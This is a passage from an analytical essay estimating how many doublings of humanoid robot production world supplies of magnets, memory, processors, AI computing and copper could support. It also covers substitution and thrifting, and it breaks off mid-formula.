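The table shows the gains from several changes, for a humanoid that now contains 3.25 kg of magnets. Each saving is included only up to the point where the next scarce element becomes the limit.

| Change | Doublings gained | Delay if robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dysprosium or terbium | 0.1 | 10 days | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 months |
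| Higher gear ratios, 2 kg of magnet | 0.7 | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| Ferrite for half the magnet mass | 1.0 | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Ferrite for four fifths | 2.3 | 7 months | 14 months | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Ferrite for four fifths, and higher gear ratios | 3.0 | 9 months | 18 months | 3 years | 6 years |

Removing the heavy rare earths would raise the worldwide production limit only from 82 million robots a year to about 89 million, because NdPr would take their place in the magnet and then limit production. The change would be far more valuable to a firm outside China, which would no longer depend on the elements that China restricts most tightly. The IEA reports that magnets with little or no heavy rare earth are between pilot and commercial scale. After the export controls of April 2025, some manufacturers also began to replace dysprosium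 and terbium with gadolinium or holmium.

Higher gear ratios would be an odd choice during very fast growth, because they would save magnets by using precision reducers, which run out after only five doublings. Robot makers would be more likely to use bigger magnets with simpler gears. Even if every humanoid had 4.5 kg of magnet instead of 3.25 kg, saturation would come only half a doubling earlier.

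Switching to ferrite magnets, which contain iron oxide and no rare earths, could reduce rare-earth use the most. The IEA describes them as about a tenth as strong as NdFeB magnets, but this refers to stored magnetic energy, which rises with the square of the field. Their field is about a third as strong, and designers can partly compensate with larger magnets and a different rotor. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be about 30 percent heavier to produce the same torque. He thinks ferrite could probably work in most joints but less well in hands, which contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets.

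The IEA is less optimistic and describes ferrite as brittle, weak at high temperatures and inefficient in compact motors. A heavier motor in the knee or elbow also adds to the load on the hip or shoulder, which would cancel some of the saving. Replacing four fifths of the magnets is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for robots that must carry their own weight. That share is more plausible for robotic arms bolted to a factory floor, and these contain far more magnet material.

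Magnet-free motors create the rotor's field with electric current. They would remove the magnet limit if robots could use them, but a joint holding still would need extra current the whole time, which would heat the motor and drain the battery. These motors suit electric cars better, and Renault has sold cars with them since 2012. If more car makers switched, robot makers could buy magnets more easily, but the saturation date would stay the same.

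Iron nitride could become a stronger alternative to ferrite. In theory it could match many NdFeB magnets, and the American firm Niron Magnetics is building a factory to make it. But it loses its magnetism too easily when hot, and nobody has yet shown that it is durable or can be mass-produced.

Japan's experience suggests how much rare earth a whole economy can save. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, the Japanese government and manufacturers redesigned motors for cars, factory equipment and hard drives. Japan's total demand for rare earths is still nearly 30 percent below its 2010 level, according to the IEA, a drop equivalent to half a doubling. The saving per product was probably larger, because Japan now uses magnets in more products.

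Recycling old robots would help much less while production is growing fast. If robots last five years and production doubles every year, the robots that wear out in a given year contain 1/32 of the magnet material that the new ones need. Recovering all of it would delay saturation by about two weeks.

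## Chips and memory

A humanoid's main computer runs the AI model that interprets camera images and chooses each movement, while dozens of simpler chips control the motors. A data centre may also do some of the computing remotely. World output of memory and processors could supply main computers for about 300 million humanoids a year, more than three times the number that magnet supply allows. The limit on remote computing is much less certain, because nobody knows within a factor of a thousand how much of it a capable robot needs. AI data centres already take about half of the world's memory, so robot makers could face a shortage while they are still minor buyers.

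### The main computer

Jetson Thor, a computer module that Nvidia sells for humanoids, has 128 GB of memory. Nvidia says it draws 130 watts and performs up to 2,070 trillion calculations a second. That speed is for 4-bit numbers, the coarsest format in common use for AI. Nvidia also lists a smaller module with 64 GB and a little over half the speed.

Tesla designed its AI5 chip for cars, robots and data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* describes it as roughly half a reticle in size. A reticle, the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once, is 858 square millimetres, so the chip covers about 430.

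Published figures for AI5's memory differ. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*, gives about 144 GB, nine times the 16 GB of Tesla's previous chip. TweakTown's *Tesla AI5 AI chip taped out in partnership with Samsung and TSMC* gives up to 192 GB of the low-power memory found in phones. Tom's Hardware counts 12 memory packages and thinks they hold graphics memory, which would total only 24 to 36 GB at the usual 2 or 3 GB each. The higher figures seem more likely, since 12 packages would give 144 GB at 12 GB each or 192 GB at 16 GB each. Thor's 128 GB is a reasonable figure for a typical robot.

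The supply figures here are round assumptions rather than published counts. For 2026, they are 40 exabytes (40 billion GB) of DRAM, the standard working memory, and 5 million wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) from the most advanced processes, roughly the 5-nanometre generation and newer. If either figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date when robots would use up that supply moves by one doubling time.

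For memory, the steps are:

40 billion GB ÷ 128 GB per robot = 312 million robots a year

312 million ÷ 16,000 = a headroom of about 19,500

log₂(19,500) = 14.3 doublings

A 300 mm wafer holds about 130 processors the size of AI5. If three quarters of them work, each wafer yields about 100, and 5 million wafers yield 500 million. That is 31,250 times the number of humanoids built in 2025, or 14.9 doublings.

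| Input | Robots a year | Doublings | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 192 GB per robot | 208 million | 13.7 | 3.4 years | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 27.3 years |
| Memory, 128 GB | 312 million | 14.3 | 3.6 years | 7.1 years | 14.3 years | 28.5 years |
| Memory, 64 GB | 625 million | 15.3 | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 15.3 years | 30.5 years |
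| Main processor | 500 million | 14.9 | 3.7 years | 7.5 years | 14.9 years | 29.9 years |

With 128 GB per robot, humanoids would need all of the world's memory output in early 2029 if production doubles every three months, summer 2032 if every six months, autumn 2039 if every year, or early 2054 if every two years. If manufacturers build 54,000 humanoids in 2026, production would reach that level after 12.5 doublings from the middle of that year. In the same four cases, the dates would then be summer 2029, autumn 2032, early 2039 and mid-2051.

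Shortages would start earlier. Bain's 2024 *Technology Report* estimates that a rise in demand of about 20 percent is very likely to cause a chip shortage. Robots would need 20 percent of world memory output when manufacturers were building about 62 million robots a year, 2.3 doublings before robots needed all of it. If robot production doubled every six months, it would reach that rate in mid-2031.

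### Chips that control the motors

Each driven joint needs a small processor, a chip that switches the current and several power transistors, all made with old, cheap processes. Denain and Rivière's figures for motion controllers imply a limit of only 3.75 million humanoids a year, less than eight doublings above the 2025 level. But those figures count finished controllers, which have a small market today, and the silicon inside them is much more plentiful.

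A robot with 40 joints would need 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, at a generous 150 per joint. A 300 mm wafer has about 70,000 square millimetres, so after waste it would supply roughly ten robots. If the world makes 60 million wafers a year with older processes, which is also a rough assumption, that is enough for 600 million robots, or 15.2 doublings. Electronics firms could therefore make many more controllers without building new chip plants. MEMS sensors, which have tiny moving parts etched into a chip, are similarly plentiful. Denain and Rivière put world output at 31 billion a year, enough for 310 million robots even at 100 sensors each. That total includes microphones and pressure sensors as well as the motion sensors a robot needs for balance.

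A firm can run short of parts even when silicon is plentiful, and a missing controller stops a production line however little silicon it contains. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) reported that its supply chain would limit growth in car production, and named electronic components as well as batteries.

### Computing in data centres

Binder's growth model includes the cost of computing to replace human thought. It relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 1 PFLOP/s, a quadrillion calculations a second, is plausibly enough to match the human brain. Since an employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, Binder allows 0.23 PFLOP/s for each worker replaced. A robot that works around the clock does the work of about four people, so it needs the full 1 PFLOP/s.

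Supply is the total computing power of the AI chips sold in a year. Suppose that in 2026 this equals 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Binder puts an eight-H100 server at 30 PFLOP/s, or 3.75 PFLOP/s per chip. The year's sales would then provide 75 million PFLOP/s, enough for 75 million new robots at 1 PFLOP/s each. That is 12.2 doublings above 2025 robot production, about the same as for magnets.

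But Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s. This ten-thousandfold range covers 13.3 doublings.

| Computing per robot | Robots a year | Doublings | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 PFLOP/s | 750,000 | 5.6 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 11.1 years |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 75 million | 12.2 | 3.0 years | 6.1 years | 12.2 years | 24.4 years |
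| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 7.5 billion | 18.8 | 4.7 years | 9.4 years | 18.8 years | 37.7 years |

The computing power each robot needs can affect when robots would use up world output of AI chips as much as the doubling time does, whereas for gears and magnets the amount per robot matters much less than the doubling time. If robot production doubles every year, going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other moves the date for chips by 13.3 years. Lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 24 months in the central case moves it by 12.2 years. At 100 PFLOP/s per robot, AI chips would run out at about the same time as precision reducers.

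Current hardware suggests that the top of the range is too high for most physical work. Jetson Thor's peak speed is about 1 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, the format behind Binder's server figure. Its designers evidently expect that to be enough to run a useful humanoid. If they are right, the robot might hardly need a data centre. This is weak evidence, though, because no existing humanoid can perform generalised tasks, as Musk said on the same earnings call. A robot might also need a large model only to plan its work, and could share one with many others. If it used 100 PFLOP/s for 1 percent of the time, it would average 1 PFLOP/s.

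The supply of AI computing is also growing much faster than that of any other robot input. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and each robot needed 1 PFLOP/s, a robot sector doubling every 12 or 24 months would never use up the supply. One doubling every six months would use it up in 18 years instead of 6, and one doubling every three months would do so in 4.6 years instead of 3. However, the growth comes partly from buying a larger share of the world's wafers and memory, which can't continue once AI has most of them.

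### Two growing demands for the same memory

Robots and data centres compete most directly for memory. The robot computers described above use ordinary memory packages, while most AI accelerators use stacked high-bandwidth memory. Largely the same companies make both types, which compete for the same production capacity. The market researcher IDC finds that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

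Competition for processors may be milder. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* describes AI chips as high in value but low in volume, so they use a small share of manufacturing capacity. Deloitte expects that a fall in AI demand would affect memory and packaging firms more than chip plants in general. But that capacity includes plants using old processes, and AI's share of the most advanced wafers is certainly larger.

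To find when the two demands together equal memory output, we can add them:

0.002 × 2^(t/T) + 20 × 2^((t − 1.5)/D) = 40

The quantities are in exabytes, and t is in years from mid-2025. Robots used about 0.002 exabytes in 2025 at 128 GB each, and their production doubles every T years. AI uses 20 exabytes at the end of 2026 (t = 1.5), and this amount doubles every D years. Output stays at 40. The results are:

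| AI's demand for memory | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at half of output | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 26.5 years |
| Grows 20 percent a year | 3.2 years | 5.0 years | 5.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Doubles every 9 months | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |

If AI's demand stays constant, it brings the date forward by only one doubling of robot production. If it grows by 20 percent a year, it largely determines the date unless robot production doubles very quickly. With robot production doubling every year, the two demands would together reach total output in autumn 2030. Manufacturers would then be building about 630,000 humanoids a year and would face a severe shortage despite using only 0.2 percent of the world's memory.

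Epoch AI finds that computing power doubles every nine months. If AI's demand for memory grew that fast, it would take all memory output in autumn 2027, but this rate probably overstates the growth in memory demand, because newer chips do more calculations per gigabyte. Memory makers are also expanding. If they raised output by 20 percent a year, AI demand that doubled every nine months would take all of it in about eleven months rather than nine. But if AI's demand also grew by only 20 percent a year, its share would stay at half, and a robot sector that doubled every year would need 18 years to use up the rest. The date therefore depends mainly on how much faster AI's demand grows than memory output, and hardly at all on how much memory a robot contains.

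### Would chips be the main limit on growth?

A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double. The reader thought doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver, and extra spending might not overcome these problems. The reader still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely, but suspected that chips could become the limit after perhaps four doublings.

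In a reply posted as djbinder, Binder argued that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold growth back, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Binder added that if chip plants take longer to build than other factories, the economy can compensate by making the chip industry larger. Binder was describing an economy already arranged for fast growth, and assumed that AI needs about as much computing as the brain. Binder accepted that growth could slow greatly if AI needed a thousand times as much, but expected falling computing costs to remove that drag before long.

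In Binder's model, with factories running as they do now, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years. Growth remains very fast by historical standards, but saturation would take more than 50% longer to arrive. Binder's claim in a later essay that such a rise wouldn't slow growth significantly is therefore a little too strong.

As with mining, a small share of the economy is weaker evidence about the early years, because a small industry can still be slow to expand. The model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* groups the economy into 71 sectors, so it could count spare capacity elsewhere in electronics as capacity to make advanced chips. Binder acknowledged in the exchange that a larger sector might hide a chip bottleneck and planned to check.

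Long delivery times would make the expansion hard. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives a delivery time of 12 to 18 months for an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which weigh 180 tons and cost about $300 million each. With an 18-month wait, chipmakers that wanted to double output every year would need 1.8 times as much capacity on order as they had running. Doubling every six months would require 7 times as much, and doubling every three months would require 63 times as much. Binder's answer works reasonably well for yearly doubling, but the fastest case would require an implausible number of orders.

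The same essay estimates that AGI would raise growth in advanced chip output from 14 percent a year to only 17 or 18 percent. Engineers would still have to run real wafers through a plant to find out why chips fail, because thousands of production steps interact in ways they don't fully understand. But the essay assumes that AI does all the office and engineering work while humanoid robots are still unavailable, so its estimate is of little use for an economy with millions of robots that could build plants and repair equipment.

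Even if the estimate is right, the acceleration from AGI would barely change when robots use up processor output. With robot production doubling every year, humanoids would use up advanced chip output after 18.4 years if chip output grew 14 percent a year, and after 19.5 years if it grew 17.5 percent. The difference shrinks to about two and a half months if robot production doubles every six months, and to about two weeks if it doubles every three months. The dates would change much more if robots made chip output double every year or two, but the two sides have little direct evidence about that.

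Shortages of skilled workers could also slow the industry. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that these shortages make it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 10³⁶ calculations in total by 2034. This is a very loose limit on robots, because a robot running all year at 1 PFLOP/s performs about 3 × 10²² calculations, so the total would be enough for some 30 trillion robot-years. Negele and colleagues also consider a large expansion of chip production plausible.

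Another reader asked Binder whether the argument applied to all chips or only to the most advanced ones, since older kinds should be much easier to scale up. Robot motor controllers already use older processes, and a robot's main processor could be made on one without EUV machines, though it would be larger and run hotter. Memory is harder to substitute, because a model that needs 128 GB needs that much on any processor.

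### Tesla's plan to make its own chips

Tesla expects chips to limit its robot production. On a call in January 2026, Musk said the company would have to build a very large plant for processors, memory and packaging to remove a probable constraint "in three or four years" (Bloomberg, *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips*, 2026). VectorShift's summary of the call (2026) adds that memory might be a bigger limit than processors. In July Musk told investors that without the plant, called Terafab, Tesla wouldn't have enough AI chips to scale up production of its Optimus robot.

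A million Optimus robots a year, each with one AI5 chip and 144 GB of memory, would need about 10,000 wafers, or 0.2 percent of the assumed advanced output, and 0.4 percent of the world's memory. Ten million would need 2 percent of the wafers and 4 percent of the memory. These shares are too small to explain Musk's warning on their own. It makes more sense if other buyers have already reserved most of the supply, or if Tesla hopes to build far more than ten million robots a year. Musk was also arguing for a very expensive factory, which is a reason to treat his forecast with some caution.

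Tesla's data centres will compete with its robots for the AI5 chip. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) reports that AI5 will go to robots and data centres first, because the older chip is good enough for cars. TSMC and Samsung will both manufacture AI5, which reduces the risk of depending on one supplier. But the schedule has slipped repeatedly. According to Electrek (2026), Musk first promised AI5 in cars by the second half of 2025, and Tesla later moved volume production to mid-2027.

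Tesla and SpaceX announced Terafab, a $25 billion project, in March 2026, and Intel joined in April to make and package the chips. By July, Tesla had ordered equipment for a smaller development plant in Austin, where it wants to design, make and test chips in one place. It hadn't announced where the main plant would be. If the main plant took three years to build, it would open in the second half of 2029 at the earliest. Musk expects the shortage to have begun by then.

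## Copper, and where to draw the boundary of the robot sector

World copper output could supply about 3 billion humanoids a year if they needed copper only for their own motors, batteries and wiring. Robot production would have to double more than 17 times from its 2025 level to reach that number, about five doublings beyond the magnet limit. But a robot also needs an electricity supply, a factory to build it and perhaps a data centre, and together these probably contain several times as much copper as the robot. Including them lowers the limit to between 300 and 500 million robots a year.

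### The robot alone

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of supply and demand up to 2040, estimates that a 60 kg humanoid contains 4 to 8 kg of copper. Motors and actuators account for 2 to 3.5 kg, wiring and connectors for 1 to 2 kg, the battery for 0.5 to 1.5 kg, and sensors and chips for 0.5 to 1 kg. CRU's *The next commodity battleground* gives the same total range. Adamas Intelligence's calculation for 10 billion robots implies about 9 kg each.

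According to the S&P Global study, having a billion humanoids in operation by 2040 would require 1.6 million tonnes of copper that year, for the 205 million robots built in 2040 at 8 kg each. In the study's scenario of 10 billion humanoids, manufacturers would build 2.1 billion in 2040 and use 16.5 million tonnes. The first two sections wrongly treated those 16.5 million tonnes as the copper in all 10 billion robots, so the figure of 1.65 kg per robot and the fivefold disagreement with Adamas Intelligence were mistakes. In the 10 billion scenario, the robots built in 2040 would need almost three quarters of present mine output, not 5 percent.

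At 8 kg each, 10 billion robots would contain 80 million tonnes of copper, fairly close to the 92 million that Adamas Intelligence's managing director gave. The two sources still differ almost threefold on copper demand in 2040, because Adamas Intelligence has production nearly doubling every year until the end of its forecast, while the study uses an adoption curve that flattens.

For supply, 28 million tonnes a year is a reasonable round figure for refined copper. Metalnomist's *Global Refined Copper Surplus Expands as Smelter Output Outpaces Demand* (2026) puts refined output in 2025 at 28.54 million tonnes, and Flanagan puts it at 29 million, which would delay saturation by only a twentieth of a doubling. Mines produced 23 million tonnes. The two totals can't be added together, because most refined copper is mined copper at a later stage. With 9 kg per robot, the steps are:

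28 billion kg ÷ 9 kg per robot = 3.1 billion robots a year

3.1 billion ÷ 16,000 = a headroom of about 194,000

log₂(194,000) = 17.6 doublings

| Supply and copper per robot | Robots a year | Doublings | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined copper, 9 kg | 2.6 billion | 17.3 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 17.3 years | 34.6 years |
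| Refined copper, 9 kg | 3.1 billion | 17.6 | 4.4 years | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 35.1 years |
| Refined copper, 4 kg | 7.0 billion | 18.7 | 4.7 years | 9.4 years | 18.7 years | 37.5 years |

If the count starts in mid-2025, humanoids with 9 kg of copper each would need all refined copper output in late 2029, spring 2034, early 2043 or the second half of 2060. If it starts from 54,000 robots in 2026, the dates are mid-2030, spring 2034, spring 2042 and early 2058.

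Today's robots hardly affect the copper market. The 54,000 humanoids of 2026 will contain about 490 tonnes of copper. The world's road vehicles used 4 million tonnes in 2025, by S&P Global's estimate, which would be enough for more than 400 million humanoids.

### Power, computing and factories

A robot sector that keeps growing has to build much more than robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that extracts materials, makes parts, assembles robots, and builds its own factories, power plants and chips. Which of these to include depends on the question. An estimate of how long the whole expansion could continue has to include the power plants, but a robot maker who wants to know whether it can buy enough copper wire can ignore them.

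Electricity is the easiest addition to estimate. Tesla's Optimus draws about 0.5 kW in intensive work, and Adamas Intelligence expects its 2.3 kWh battery to last about eight hours of mixed work, an average of about 0.3 kW. A larger robot that worked harder might average 1 kW. If it ran around the clock, it would use about 8,800 kWh a year, roughly 70 percent of what the average American uses.

S&P Global estimates that solar power takes about 2.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt, or 2.2 kg per kilowatt, including cables and transformers. If panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average, a robot that draws 0.3 kW needs 1.5 kW of panels and 3.3 kg of copper. A robot that draws 1 kW needs 5 kW of panels and 11 kg of copper. S&P Global also estimates that onshore wind takes 1.3 tonnes per megawatt and that wind farms 85 km out at sea take 5.8, most of it in the cable to shore.

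Robots that run on solar power also need batteries if they work at night. The study's figures for 2025 imply about 2.6 kg of copper per kilowatt of grid batteries, which typically run for only a few hours. If getting through a night takes four sets of batteries, they add about 3 kg of copper for the smaller load and 10 kg for the larger.

The study's forecast for data centres is a rough guide to how much grid copper robots would need. It attributes 0.5 million tonnes of copper in transmission and distribution to data centres in 2040, when builders would add 36 GW of them. That is 14 kg per kilowatt, or 4 to 14 kg per robot. The figure for robots could be higher, because most large data centres connect directly to transmission lines, which are mainly aluminium, while robots in homes and small workshops would rely more on local cables, which are often copper. The study also attributes 0.5 million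 tonnes in renewable power to data centres, again 14 kg per kilowatt. This is between the 11 kg for solar panels alone and the 21 kg for panels with batteries, so those estimates are roughly the right size.

An AI data centre contains about 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt. An eight-H100 server provides 30 PFLOP/s and draws about 10 kW, so a robot that needs 1 PFLOP/s of remote computing needs about a third of a kilowatt. That adds 13 kg of copper in the data centre and another 12 kg in its power supply. This layer is the least certain because the plausible range for computing is so wide. The copper is negligible at 0.01 PFLOP/s but reaches about 2.5 tonnes per robot at 100 PFLOP/s. At that upper figure, there would be enough copper for 11 million robots a year but only enough AI chips for 750,000.

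The copper needed for new factories, per robot made, depends on how fast production is growing. As an illustrative guess, suppose the factories of robot makers and their suppliers contain 20 kg of copper for each robot they can make in a year. If production doubles every year (a continuous growth rate of 69 percent), builders must add 0.69 units of yearly capacity for every robot made, which takes 14 kg of copper. If production doubles every three months, they must add 2.8 units, which takes 55 kg. If production stays constant, they need no new factories.

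The table adds the layers one at a time for a robot sector that doubles every year.

| Layer | Copper if the robot draws 0.3 kW | Copper if it draws 1 kW | Doublings removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 9 kg | 9 kg | none |
| Solar panels | 3 kg | 11 kg | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Batteries for the night | 3 kg | 10 kg | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Grid | 4 kg | 14 kg | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Data centre and its power supply | 25 kg | 25 kg | 2.3 to 2.9 |
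| Factories | 14 kg | 14 kg | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Total | 58 kg | 83 kg | |

The order in which layers are added affects how much each one seems to matter. For the 1 kW robot, 14 kg of grid copper removes more than half a doubling, but 14 kg in factories removes only about a quarter of a doubling, because the total is already larger when factories are added.

For that robot, widening the boundary changes the time to saturation as follows.

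| What the sector includes | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | 4.4 years | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 35.1 years |
| Robots and power supply | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 15.3 years | 30.6 years |
| Also data centres | 3.7 years | 7.3 years | 14.6 years | 29.3 years |
| Also factories | 3.4 years | 7.1 years | 14.4 years | 29.0 years |

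If the sector doubles every year, a ninefold increase in copper per robot moves the date when it would use up world copper output from early 2043 to late 2039. The sector could then build about 340 million robots a year, four times as many as magnet supply allows. Copper would run out as early as magnets if each robot needed about 340 kg of it.

The total still leaves out mines, smelters, excavators and lorries. Building an electric car for every robot, with 72 kg of copper in each car, would remove only another 0.9 doublings. For comparison, miners had produced 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015, according to Flanagan's chapter, and have produced a little over 200 million since, which is roughly 100 kg for each person now alive. Robots don't need houses or air conditioners, but that average includes billions of people who own very little copper, so a heavily industrial robot economy could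 need more. A total of 340 kg per robot is possible, but it would take a much more copper-intensive economy than today's.

### Counting each tonne once

Analysts can easily count the same copper twice when they add layers. S&P Global forecasts that data centres will need 2.5 million tonnes of copper in 2040. Dividing this by the 36 GW that builders would add gives 69 tonnes per megawatt, well above the 39 tonnes per megawatt in an AI data centre itself. The difference is mostly the million tonnes that the forecast includes for power plants and lines. Adding copper for solar panels to the 69 tonnes would therefore count the power supply twice.

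Spare batteries raise the same problem. Adamas Intelligence expects operators to keep several packs per robot so that it can work around the clock. Two extra packs would add 1 to 3 kg of copper per robot, but packs charged during the day would also replace some of the grid batteries. Robots that work in a robot factory are already in the production count, so their copper shouldn't be counted again under factories.

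Forecasts of other demand can overlap with robot demand too. The S&P Global study includes 57 GW of data centres by 2040 for a "new wave" of robots, self-driving vehicles and other uses of AI. Adding the data-centre copper from the table to that forecast would count some of that copper twice.

Robots have to be replaced every few years, but solar panels and cables can last for decades, so a replacement robot can use the old one's power supply. This makes little difference while production doubles every year, because nearly all new robots are additions and need new power plants. If production levelled off and every new robot replaced an old one, copper per robot would fall from 83 kg towards the 9 kg in the robot itself, apart from repairs and renewals. A sector that used up world copper output while growing could therefore keep making robots at the same rate with a much smaller share of that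 output.

### How slowly supply is growing

There is no copper shortage at the moment. Creamer Media's *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says* (2026) reports that in April the International Copper Study Group forecast a surplus of 377,000 tonnes in 2027. That would supply 42 million humanoids at 9 kg of copper each, or 4.5 million at 83 kg. Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026) reports that in its October update the group still expected the surplus to grow in 2027 as new smelters open.

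Smelters can't raise output for long without more ore, though. The study group expected refined output to grow by 3 percent in 2027 but by only 0.4 percent in 2026, because smelters were short of copper concentrate. Miners normally pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate. *Acid test* (2026), an article about the IEA's latest minerals outlook, reports that the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero, the lowest ever agreed. Smelters have so much spare capacity that they are competing for concentrate, so mine output limits how much copper they can refine.

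New mines will add little in the next year or two. S&P Global reports that the mining company Nornickel expects new projects to contribute 0.3 million tonnes in 2026, 1 million in 2027, and larger amounts from 2028. A mine takes about 17 years on average to go from discovery to production. If robot production doubled every year, a deposit found today would start producing at about the time the robot sector needed all the world's copper. If it doubled every six months, only projects already under way would open in time.

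S&P Global's copper study expects supply to peak at about 33 million tonnes in 2030. Without further investment, output from existing mines and known projects would then fall, and total supply would be about 32 million tonnes in 2040, even though recycling would rise from 4 to 10 million. Supply would therefore grow by an average of 0.9 percent a year from 2025 to 2040. Meeting the study's forecast demand of 42 million tonnes in 2040 would require growth of 2.7 percent a year.

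Several large mining companies paid for the study, and they benefit if governments believe that a shortage is coming. The IEA is less pessimistic about demand, which it expects to grow by a little over 25 percent by 2040, to about 35 million tonnes. But it also expects mined supply to be a quarter short of requirements in 2035 if miners build only the projects now planned. Prices would rise until buyers used less or miners produced more, so the gap wouldn't appear in the statistics, but robot makers would have to compete with other buyers for copper.

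Growth in world copper output at these rates delays saturation only modestly. For the full robot sector, with 83 kg of copper per robot and yearly doubling, output growth of 0.9 percent a year delays it by about two months, and growth of 2.7 percent by seven months. If the sector doubles every 24 months instead, the delays are about nine months and two and a half years.

Slow growth in copper supply matters much more for the earlier thresholds. If supply grows by 0.9 percent a year and the robot sector doubles every year, the sector starts to take all the growth in supply when it uses 1.3 percent of the total. If only the copper in the robots is counted, the sector would reach that point in late 2036, at about 44 million robots a year. If the power supply, data centres and factories are also counted, it would reach that point in autumn 2033, at fewer than 5 million robots a year, six years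 before it needed the entire copper supply.

Temporary disruptions hardly change these dates. Accidents and other problems at mines reduced copper output by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, more than 6 percent of the world total. In 2026, shipping disruption in the Gulf and a Chinese export ban cut supplies of the sulphuric acid that producers use to make over 15 percent of mined copper. Even a permanent loss of 6 percent of supply would bring saturation forward by less than a tenth of the sector's doubling time.

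### What aluminium can replace

Aluminium conducts electricity about 60 percent as well as copper, so an aluminium wire needs a cross-section two thirds larger to carry the same current. But aluminium is less than a third as dense, so the thicker wire weighs half as much. Aluminium is therefore a good substitute where there is room for thicker wire, and most overhead power lines already use it.

Thicker wire wouldn't fit into a robot's existing motors, and using less of it would produce more heat in joints that already run hot. Robot makers might replace some of the copper wiring between the joints, but replacing even 1.5 kg would gain only a quarter of a doubling, counting only the copper in the robot itself. They would also have little reason to try, because the 9 kg of copper in a robot costs about $120 at mid-2026 prices. Copper is hard to replace in data centres too. S&P Global describes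 it as "non-negotiable" inside dense AI clusters, where thick cables would block airflow. Between racks, though, replacing copper cables with optical fibre could save 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt.

The savings are larger outside the robot. About two thirds of the copper in a solar installation is in cables and transformers, where aluminium can often replace it. If aluminium replaced half of the copper in the robot's power supply, the total per robot would fall from 83 kg to about 65 kg, and saturation would come a third of a doubling later. Replacing four fifths of the power-supply copper and half of the copper in factories would delay saturation by 0.8 doublings, or nearly ten months if the sector doubles every year.

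Other industries could also switch from copper to aluminium, leaving more copper for robots. S&P Global considers this most likely in air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and buildings. Manufacturers traditionally considered switching when copper cost 3.5 to 4 times as much as aluminium, though S&P Global thinks a single ratio is now too simple. The IEA reports that copper, aluminium and tin prices rose together by a third between January 2025 and April 2026. Manufacturers have little extra reason to switch when copper prices rise if aluminium prices rise at the same rate.

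Robots will also need aluminium for their frames. CRU estimates 17 to 25 kg per humanoid. The world produces roughly 70 million tonnes of new aluminium a year, enough for about 3 to 4 billion humanoids, which is almost the same limit as for copper. Steel could replace some of the aluminium, but the robots would be heavier.

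## How changes in material use per robot move the date

Most of the saturation dates so far are based on the assumption that future robots will contain as much of each material as today's. But manufacturers usually find ways to use less of a scarce or expensive material, which the metals industry calls thrifting. How much this delays saturation depends on the size of the saving and on whether it comes from a single redesign, steady improvement each year, or experience gained by building more robots.

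### Three formulas

If a single redesign cuts the input intensity to a fraction k of its old value, headroom grows by a factor of 1/k:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1/k)

Halving the material in each robot delays the date by one doubling time, and cutting it by 90 percent delays it by 3.3 doubling times. The delay is the same whenever the redesign arrives, as long as factories adopt it before the sector uses up world output.

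If intensity falls by a fixed percentage every year, it has a halving time, which is about 13.5 years for a fall of 5 percent a year. This works like growth in supply, because the rate of saving is subtracted from the growth rate of robot production:

time to saturation = log₂(headroom) ÷ (1/robot doubling time − 1/intensity halving time)

Robots never use up the supply if intensity halves at least as fast as production doubles.

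Savings can also depend on how many robots manufacturers have built. Suppose intensity falls by a fraction L, the learning rate, each time production doubles. Each doubling then multiplies demand for the material by 2(1 − L) instead of 2, so:

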